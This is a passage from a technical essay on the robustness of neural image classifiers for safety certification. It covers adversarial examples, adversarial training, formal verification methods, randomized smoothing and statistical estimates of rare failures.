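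Critics have narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible content leaks into the randomly relabelled set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the result when a fixed rule sets the new labels, because the visible content then points to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of perturbation exist.

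*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that many of the hidden patterns are tied to visible ones, so they are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are useful in general, because truly useful features should also help with other learning methods. That objection matters less for a safety classifier because it normally learns from labelled pictures, the setting in which Ilyas and colleagues found the patterns.

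### Instability as part of the task

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argue that networks are unstable because of how engineers pose the problem. They rely partly on the boundary argument given earlier, that a classifier with at least two labels must change its answer somewhere. They add that training sets usually give each picture one label even when it shows several things. If one photograph of a cat and a dog is labelled "cat" and a similar one is labelled "dog", the network has to learn an abrupt change of answer that corresponds to nothing in the scene. A track camera with two signals in view would raise the same difficulty. They propose labelling everything in the picture.

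They also point out that shifting or mirroring a picture usually preserves its label, so a picture near the boundary has many altered copies that are also near it. The number of copies grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels. But they concede that this should matter less at high resolution, because the volume of a ball with a small fixed radius shrinks much faster than the number of copies grows. They infer that the chance of landing near the boundary goes to zero.

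This inference seems wrong. The boundary is a surface, and balls centred on its points can together cover most of the space even if each has negligible volume. In the linear example, the squared weights add up to 1, so a picture's L2 distance from the boundary equals its margin. If every pixel took an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the threshold were the average score, about two thirds of all pictures would lie within 0.29 of the boundary. Real pictures are not random like this, so their distance from the boundary has to be measured.

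The argument from the task shows that some unstable inputs must exist, but it does not explain why an attack with changes of 0.03 per pixel can reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. That would be unavoidable only if pictures with different labels were very close together.

### Real pictures leave room for a stable classifier

Yang and colleagues measured how close pictures with different labels are to each other. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart. For each training and test picture, they found the L∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. They then compared the smallest of these distances with the perturbation sizes that researchers usually test.

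| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training pictures with different labels | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture with a different label | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

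The smallest distances are about three to seven times ε in the first three collections and 36 times ε in the last. The last column shows half these ratios because r is half the distance. Every value there is above 1, though SVHN's is not far above it. Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of pictures, including some that occur twice with different labels; in SVHN they removed three out of 73,257. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but it describes typical distances, while the argument depends on the smallest.

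Separation implies that a stable and accurate classifier exists, and the proof constructs one. This classifier computes the distance from an input to the nearest possible picture of each class and picks the closest class. A genuine picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from the dogs and more than r from the others. The label is therefore correct throughout the ball of radius r around the picture, so the classifier is astute at every genuine picture.

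Nobody can build this classifier, because it needs the set of all possible dog pictures. With only the training pictures available, a new dog picture may be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. Separation guarantees a minimum distance between dog and cat pictures, but it does not guarantee that the training set contains a dog picture close to the new one. The measured distances also come from a sample, and adding pictures can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation for the whole distribution.

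To test whether ordinary network designs could represent such a classifier, they also trained networks with the test pictures included in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 100% of the test pictures correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. The figures were 100% and 99.90% for SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% for MNIST. So a standard network can be both accurate and robust on these pictures. Because the training data included the test pictures, the experiment is not evidence that training produces a network that is accurate and robust on new pictures.

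A network trained in the ordinary way, without the test pictures, labelled 93.81% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but none correctly when they were attacked. Yang and colleagues searched around each test picture for the greatest change in the network's scores per unit of distance. The average was 426, compared with 13 to 28 for networks trained to be robust. At a rate of 426, changing each pixel by 0.031 would shift the ten class scores by about 13 in total. Ordinary training fits the scores at the training pictures but does not control how they change between those pictures.

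Steepness alone doesn't explain how robust a network is, partly because it depends on the scale of the scores. Two of the networks had nearly the same steepness, about 28, but under attack one classified 21% of the test pictures correctly and the other 44%. A larger problem is that robustness on training pictures often doesn't extend to new ones. One robustly trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for all three robust training methods Yang and colleagues combined it with, but gaps of 26 to 44 percentage points remained on CIFAR-10.

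*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. Even when the classes are separated, the size of the network needed for robustness on new inputs may grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the data vary in only a few dimensions, the growth is exponential in that smaller number. The result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't prove that photographs are among them. It does show that a robust classifier can exist but be impractical to build.

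### Training against perturbations, and its price

Developers can ask for stability directly. In adversarial training, the algorithm searches the ball around each training picture for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. Written as a formula, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

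where L is the loss, f_θ gives the class scores and y is the correct label. The network thus loses its reward for patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single-step search, which made the method practical. On handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly lowered the error rate on unperturbed digits. Developers now commonly use ten search steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Asante and colleagues reduce the computation by perturbing only the 20–30% of pictures around which the scores change most, and report comparable or better robustness.

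Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. The best one for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. Small networks do much worse, and a 2025 method compared in *Robust Alignment* (2026) reaches about 51% robust and 82% ordinary accuracy. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong networks with robust accuracies between 42% and 62% against changes of only up to 4/255 per pixel.

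*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Its classifier includes random steps that an attack has to average out, so the figure comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable with Bunzel's.

More computing power will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated their robust accuracy, which levelled off at about 90%. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on pictures altered to fool the best network, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their labels. This qualifies the separation result, because an altered picture of a horse can be far from every other class in the collection and still not look like a horse, in which case the network should not be judged against the original label.

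Robust networks do not necessarily have the same category boundaries as people, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks gave different labels, and showed them to 60 people. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch because only one of two networks that disagree can match a given person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

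Robust networks are also usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The robust network did better in only two cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods, and their measurements make it plausible that better methods could avoid it on these collections. But an assessor has to judge the classifiers that exist now. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.4% of unperturbed pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network of any design. If the operational profile consists mostly of unperturbed pictures, replacing the ordinary network with the robust one would make p, the failure probability per input, almost 13 times as large.

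## Proving that no perturbation in a given range changes the answer

When an attack finds no failure point around a picture, either none exists or the attack missed one. A verifier is a program that can settle the question by proving that every input in the ball gets the same label. It uses the network's weights to calculate how far the scores can move over the whole ball, because there are too many inputs to try one by one. Even if each pixel can only stay as it is or move up or down by one brightness step, a 10,000-pixel picture has 3^10,000 variants.

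### A lower bound on the margin

The engineer specifies the input, the norm and the radius ε, and requires the original label's score to stay above every other label's score throughout the resulting ball. The margin is the original label's score minus another label's score. The verifier calculates a lower bound on each margin over the ball, and if all the bounds are positive, no perturbation within the ball can change the label.

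Consider a network with two inputs and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

The step that replaces a negative sum with zero is usually called ReLU. The score for "proceed" is h₁ and the score for "stop" is h₂. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the label is "stop" and the margin h₂ − h₁ is 0.3. The engineer wants to know whether the label stays "stop" under every change of up to 0.1 in each input.

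Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This bound does not show whether the margin can become negative.

The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. The lowest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.5, while the highest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.7. A method that keeps the formulas avoids this mistake. Neither sum becomes negative anywhere in the ball, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin is

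(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 0.5

The first input cancels out of the margin. The smallest possible x₂ is 0.3, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.1 and no perturbation in the range changes the label.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls such methods abstraction-based, because they replace the exact set of values with a simpler set that contains it. Intervals are the simplest choice, and other shapes keep some of the linear dependence between units. In bound propagation, the verifier passes such bounds through the network layer by layer, and their looseness accumulates. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger, approximate verifiers more often fail to prove robustness that does hold.

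### Splitting into cases

With ε = 0.14, the same example becomes harder. The difference x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, so the first unit is off in one part of the ball and on in the rest. Such a unit is unstable, and no single linear formula describes its output. Bound propagation encloses the output between straight lines instead. The upper line runs from 0 at −0.08 to 0.48 at 0.48:

h₁ ≤ (6/7) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.08)

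With this line in place of h₁, the lower bound on the margin is smallest at (0.46, 0.26), where it is 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02. This is slightly below zero, so the proof fails again.

Treating the two states of the unit separately solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is on and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, whose minimum is 0.02. If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off and the margin is h₂, which is at least 0.22. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't yet prove until it has proved every case or found a failure point. This is called branch and bound. In this example the robustness radius is 0.15, so at ε = 0.16 the verifier would find a failure point, such as (0.6, 0.24), where "proceed" scores 0.36 and "stop" scores 0.34.

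α,β-CROWN, the winning tool at the 2026 verification competition, combines these steps. Its developers report in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that it optimises the bounds by gradient ascent, includes each case's defining restrictions in the bound, and runs on graphics processors.

### Exact methods and why the worst case is hard

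Mixed-integer programming hands the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Suppose an unstable unit has a sum t between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and an output h. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, describes its state:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, these conditions force h = t, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver minimises the margin subject to the conditions for all units. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions together give exactly the upper line used above. Solvers typically begin with this easier problem and then branch on the switches.

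Constraint solvers such as Marabou instead search the ball for an input at which the classifier chooses a rival class. Any such input is a failure point. If the solver shows that the constraints contradict each other, it has proved robustness. Both kinds of method are complete, meaning that they always decide the question given enough time and memory.

Verification can take an enormous amount of time. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because running the network once is enough to check whether a given perturbation changes the answer. Proving that it is also NP-hard requires showing that a verifier could be used to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

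A benchmark in the 2026 competition indicates how, by turning the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 for false and 1 for true, so the allowed inputs form an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. For the clause above, one unit computes ReLU(C − A − B). This is 1 if A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination. Two further units per variable compute

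ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

which is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between, so it penalises half-true values. The sum of all these terms reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum stays above zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real queries are much easier. A network with k unstable units has at most 2^k cases, and the example with ε = 0.1 had none of these units. A larger ball usually makes more units unstable, which is why verification gets slower as ε grows.

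### What the latest competition reached

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and far fewer units can switch on or off when only one pixel changes. Developers simplified other networks to make verification feasible. The two vision transformers, a design common in current image models, had only two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their queries allowed changes of one brightness step per pixel. In a benchmark on camera movement, the camera shifted by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

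Run times are clearer for a set of networks trained to be easy to verify, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed as a benchmark. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

| Pictures and ε | Network | Labelled correctly | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
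| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the public ranking keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, more than twice the proved figure in the third row. The verifier left only 1.34% of the pictures in that row undecided, so slow verification does not explain the difference. The main reason is that training for provability produces a much less accurate network, which labels only 57% of unperturbed pictures correctly.

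A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it is faulty. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its benchmarks contain known or hidden failure points to expose faulty tools. Rounding is a subtler problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. When two scores nearly tie, a network can therefore give different answers on different machines. An engineer can guard against this by requiring a margin somewhat above zero.

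### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers need the weights and slow down as networks grow. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works at any size, but it certifies a different classifier. The engineer adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the network gives most often over all such noisy copies. If that label has probability p, and p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within the L2 distance

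R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The label loses the most probability when a flat boundary separates the copies that keep the label from the rest, and the picture moves straight towards that boundary. The label's probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. The label keeps more probability in every other case, so the radius holds for any network.

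Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The engineer has to choose the label to test before drawing this sample, for example by using a smaller, separate one. If the chosen label is "stop" and the network gives it to all of 1,000 copies, then by the rule of three p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 0.69. A million copies without an exception would raise the radius only to 1.13. The procedure can overstate a radius up to 5% of the time, so an engineer who certifies thousands of pictures needs a much stricter confidence level.

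The certificate covers the vote over noisy copies, and the original network may still change its answer on pictures almost identical to the one tested. To use the certificate, the system in service must also classify by voting, which might take a thousand runs of the network per camera picture. Because the vote uses a random sample of noisy copies, it can occasionally come out wrong. Noise with σ = 0.25 is also heavy, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, so developers usually have to train the network on noisy pictures and accept some loss of accuracy. The radius is also smaller when measured in L∞, because an L2 distance of 0.69 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels changes each pixel by less than two brightness steps. Still, the radius covers every perturbation within that L2 distance, whereas a sampling-based estimate of instability measures only how often random perturbations change the label.

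### A runway classifier and a satellite

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a prototype classifier from Airbus in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The classifier has about 8,000 ReLU units and sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale pictures into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. They examined only the 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures that it labelled correctly.

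They considered three kinds of change: independent noise in every pixel, a shift in overall brightness, and a change of contrast. To verify robustness to brightness changes, they added a layer in front of the network that takes one extra input, b, and adds it to every pixel. The verifier then lets b vary within a range while the original pixel values stay fixed. This turns a brightness change into a query that ordinary verification tools accept.

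For each picture, they combined five noise levels up to 0.2 with six brightness levels up to 0.5. A proof for a large range also covers every smaller range within it, and a failure point in a small range also lies in every larger range that contains it. This let them skip 59% of the queries, but they still had to run Marabou 13,231 times. They allowed 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per picture, and 48 pictures exceeded the limits.

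The network was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since weather and time of day are harder to control than a camera's noise. But the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the noise query allows 1,024 pixels to change independently in the most damaging combination, while the brightness query varies only one number. Real sensor noise is random and, as in the weighted-sum example, rarely produces that combination, so a failed noise proof does not mean that a noisy camera would cause errors.

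*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) studies software that detects early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. Ordinary code first condenses measurements of spin rate and friction into histograms. Two networks, each with a single hidden layer of 10 units, then classify the histograms by type of fault and urgency. Marabou can always decide robustness queries for networks this small.

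The network's input is a histogram that separate code computes from a series of measurements. The engineers want to know what happens when the measurements change, but no available tool could calculate which histograms the code might then produce. Longuet and colleagues therefore perturbed each series 10 times and recorded the lowest and highest value of every histogram bar. They then verified the network for all histograms between these limits. Using 100 perturbations widened the limits by only about 2% and took nine times as long.

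The resulting proof holds for the network within the sampled limits. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the whole system, because an eleventh perturbation may produce a histogram outside those limits. The results are still useful for finding weak spots. Rescaling the measurements by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, while removing up to half of the data points made little difference for most classes. Many failures only confused one urgency level with another, and the networks did better when they just had to tell a fault from no fault.

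### Proofs for a whole test set

An assessor needs results for many test inputs, and running a complete verifier on each one is slow. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, BaVerLy, speeds this up by verifying similar inputs together. It groups images that activate mostly the same units. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, where images with the same label tend to be more alike, and then verifies the rest of the network for the whole group. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the tool picks out a suspect ball, checks it alone and continues with the others.

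On networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLU units, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one. In the best case, the time to verify 100 handwritten digits fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75. For a larger digit network with ε = 0.03, verifying 100 pictures took 8 hours instead of 27. Even at this faster rate, verifying the 30,000 test pictures that the rule of three requires would take 2,400 hours, although engineers could divide the work among many machines.

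The method shares calculations between inputs, but it does not extend the proof to new inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that the two closest MNIST test digits are 0.33 apart in L∞. Balls of radius 0.03 around the test digits therefore do not touch, and a typical new digit will lie outside all of them.

Bosman and colleagues studied how the robustness radius varies across a test set. For each picture, they searched a grid of 200 values of ε, repeatedly narrowing the range between the largest ε proved robust and the smallest ε at which a failure point was found. They tested 12 networks trained on MNIST with standard training, using the correctly classified pictures among the first 100 training and first 100 test digits. Each training digit took an average of about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time.

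The distribution of radii shows differences between networks that can be missed at a single ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its training digits and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%. The radii depended on the network as well as the picture. Their average rank correlation between pairs of networks was only 0.39 on test digits, so a picture whose classification is easy to change in one network may be quite stable in another.

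For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could make it possible to judge a network without verifying many inputs. I would not extend this to a safety limit, since

 a sample of at most 100 pictures says little about the rare ones with very small radii, which matter most. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not follow the log-normal pattern either. For many of the networks trained on colour photographs or traffic signs, complete verification was too slow to give a dependable distribution.

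In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues condense the distribution of radii into one number. The engineer chooses what share of inputs may fail, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest ε that all the other inputs withstand. They needed at least 200 verified inputs to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, or about 100 if they assumed the radii were log-normal.

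A strict safety target eliminates this reduction in sample size. Suppose the tolerated share is 0.0001 and the engineer assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. To use the smallest radius in a sample as a lower limit with 95% confidence, the engineer needs a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the weakest 0.01% of inputs. By the rule of three, that again takes about 30,000 pictures. Assuming a log-normal shape reduces the number, but the result then depends on how well the curve fits in a region where the engineer has almost no data.

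### Violations that an expert would accept

A verifier reports a violation whenever the label changes, even if the new label is reasonable. A small change may make a sloppy handwritten 4 look like a 9, and few people would then consider the label 9 a mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often verifiers report such violations. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and counted a violation as a false alarm if an expert might give the perturbed picture the same new label.

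Afzal and colleagues used other networks in place of the expert and accepted a label if about 30% of them predicted it. By this test, 5.7% of the violations across all the MNIST runs were false alarms, as were 3.4% of those for CIFAR-10. They then checked one run from each dataset by hand and found 79 false alarms among 695 violations for MNIST (11%) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%). (They state 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match the counts.) The networks had missed more than half of these false alarms.

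About nine in ten violations were real errors, so the objection is correct but limited, at least for these networks and perturbation sizes. Afzal and colleagues also changed the query so that the network could give any label that the other networks accepted for the original picture. In the MNIST run they had checked by hand, false alarms fell to 3%, but the number of pictures with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. Most pictures with a false alarm evidently also had a real failure point nearby.

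In a safety application, an engineer should choose the allowed alternative labels carefully. If a dim signal could pass for either "stop" or "proceed", accepting both would mean that the check no longer flags a change from "stop" to "proceed", even though that change is still dangerous. Accepting only "stop" for such pictures would be safer, and is a form of targeted robustness.

### Proofs about all inputs

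Global robustness verifiers give guarantees that also cover untested inputs between the balls. The tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen encodes two copies of the network in one mixed-integer program, one copy for an unknown picture and the other for its perturbed version. The solver searches for the threshold described earlier, the margin above which the perturbation never changes the label. If time runs out, the solver still returns a lower and an upper limit for the threshold, and the perturbation is guaranteed not to change the label of any input whose margin is above the upper limit.

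The guarantee is more useful when more real pictures exceed the threshold. For a digit network with 2,077 units, the threshold for a black square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner was 2% of the largest margin the network can produce, and the solver took about two minutes. The most confidently classified digits in the dataset reached 42%, so the guarantee can cover real digits. For a rotation of 10 degrees, the threshold was 79%, so the guarantee covered none of the digits in the dataset. In a network with 550 units, where each pixel could change by up to 0.05, three hours of computing narrowed the threshold only to between 23% and 44%. The most confident digits reached 30%, so the guarantee may not cover any of them.

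These networks had between 20 and 2,077 units. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen confirm that global verifiers do not scale to the networks that local ones can handle. Longuet and colleagues tried an approach between local and global verification for the satellite. They defined a region of histograms by limits on each bar and on a weighted sum of the bars, and proved that the network gives the same label throughout the region. This worked for three of the four classes of one fault type, although the region for the least urgent class left out 11% of the recorded histograms. They found no such region for the other fault type, even though the network has only 10 hidden units.

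## Estimating instability by sampling and finding the inputs that fail

Most image classifiers in use are too large for complete verification, but anyone who can run one can test it on perturbed images. An engineer may want to know how much of a perturbation ball fails, or to find an input that fails. These tasks need different methods, and their results can give opposite impressions of the same network's robustness.

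### Random sampling and rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the failing share is to draw perturbations at random from a stated distribution, run the network on each perturbed picture and count the label changes. If the label changes in 30 of 10,000 runs, the estimated failing share is 0.3% and the estimated probabilistic robustness is 99.7%. These runs take much less work than new test pictures, because nobody has to collect or label anything.

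Rare failures make the method slow. The typical relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 failures. If one perturbation in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs, or 28 hours for one test picture at 1,000 runs per second. An engineer who stops after 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. By the rule of three, the engineer can then conclude only that the failing share is below 0.03%.

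Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reached rarer failures with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that dates back to calculations of particle transmission in 1951. It uses the lead of the strongest rival label, which is the rival's score minus the original label's score. The lead is negative while the label holds, and reaches zero or more at a failure point. With 1,000 samples, the method works as follows:

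1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and sort them by the rival's lead.
2. Set a cut-off at the 100th highest lead, so that 10% of the perturbations pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps. If a step would leave the ball or take the lead below the cut-off, the copy stays where it is.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the cut-off reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed in each round.

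Suppose the rival's lead follows a bell curve with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. The true failure probability is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The cut-off is about −3.7 in the first round and rises to −2.7, −1.9, −1.3, −0.7 and −0.2 over the next five. In the seventh round, about 29% of the perturbations have a lead above zero, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

If each copy takes 100 random steps per round, the calculation needs about 600,000 runs of the network. Under ideal conditions, the result would typically be off by about a quarter. Plain sampling would need about 60 million runs for the same accuracy. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because a tenfold drop in probability adds only one round.

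Webb and colleagues tried both methods on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already checked the network against 500 properties and found that 172 of them can be violated. Plain sampling failed to find violations of eight of these, even with 10 billion random inputs per property. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none for the other 328, and a typical run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

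The method gives a biased estimate if the copies don't spread out enough between rounds. It also searches by moving toward inputs where the rival class's lead is larger, so it can miss a small pocket of failures if the lead doesn't rise around it.

If the ball contains no failure points, the cut-off never reaches zero. The engineer therefore stops when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which Webb and colleagues set at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. Estimates this small can't predict how often a camera will cause errors, because no description of camera noise is accurate enough. They are more useful for comparing networks. In the same experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 rounds, the share of changes of up to 0.3 that caused errors began to grow, which a check at 0.1 would not have revealed.

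### Bounds with a stated confidence

Splitting gives an estimate without a guarantee. To get a guarantee, an engineer can choose a tolerated failure share, say 1%, and a confidence level, say 99.9%, in advance and treat the sampling as a hypothesis test. If 688 random perturbations in a row keep the label, the engineer can reject the hypothesis that more than 1% of perturbations fail, because the chance of such a run would then be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, which is just under 0.001. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) call this property PAC robustness in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to the 1% and "probably" to the 99.9%.

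If some perturbations fail, the engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the average differs from its true value by t or more with a probability of at most

2 · e^(−2nt²)

To estimate the failing share to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, the engineer needs about 38,000 runs. Estimating it to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 380 million, because the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error, t. The inequality holds for any network and any distribution of perturbations, but because it is so general, it requires many runs when failures are rare.

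Counting label changes also ignores how close each perturbed picture came to failing. Li and colleagues use this information in their tool, DeepPAC. It fits a linear formula to the rival's lead at the sampled points, with a band around it wide enough to contain every sampled value. In their small example, two inputs each range from −1 to 1. From 2,182 samples, the tool finds that the lead is about

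−22.41 + 2.80·x₁ − 9.10·x₂, give or take 9.82

The formula is highest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it gives −10.51. Adding 9.82 gives −0.69, which is negative, so the network passes. The tool therefore checks the most dangerous corner of the ball even if no sample fell there. But the guarantee allows up to 1% of the ball to lie outside the band, and that 1% could contain a failure point.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead bound the average error over a whole test set. They add random noise to all the inputs, repeat this many times, and report the error that 95% of the repetitions stay below. Plotting this limit against the noise level shows how quickly a network's error grows with the noise. However, an average can hide a few inputs that fail under very little noise.

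### Checking each answer in service

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes sampling while the classifier is in use. For every picture, its monitor generates 1,000 random perturbations and counts how many keep the label. The system accepts the answer if the count is above a threshold and otherwise passes the picture to a person. The idea is that an adversarial example often lies in a small misclassified region, so random perturbations restore the original label.

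The perturbation size and the threshold differ by label. Katz and colleagues chose them by trying many combinations on correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures and on attacked versions of those pictures. They then tested the monitor on held-out pictures. For one of the two networks, it flagged between 88% and 99% of the attacked pictures, depending on the label. An earlier detector, which examines the network's internal values, caught 43% to 57%.

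The drawback was a large number of false alarms. The monitor accepted 99% of the genuine frogs but only 51% of the genuine cats, so a person would have to check almost half of the correctly labelled cat pictures. Even for frogs, false alarms would far outnumber attacks if attacks were rare. If an attacker alters one picture in 10,000, the monitor flags about 100 genuine frogs for every altered picture. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. They cite guidance that limits failure conditions required to be extremely improbable to a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

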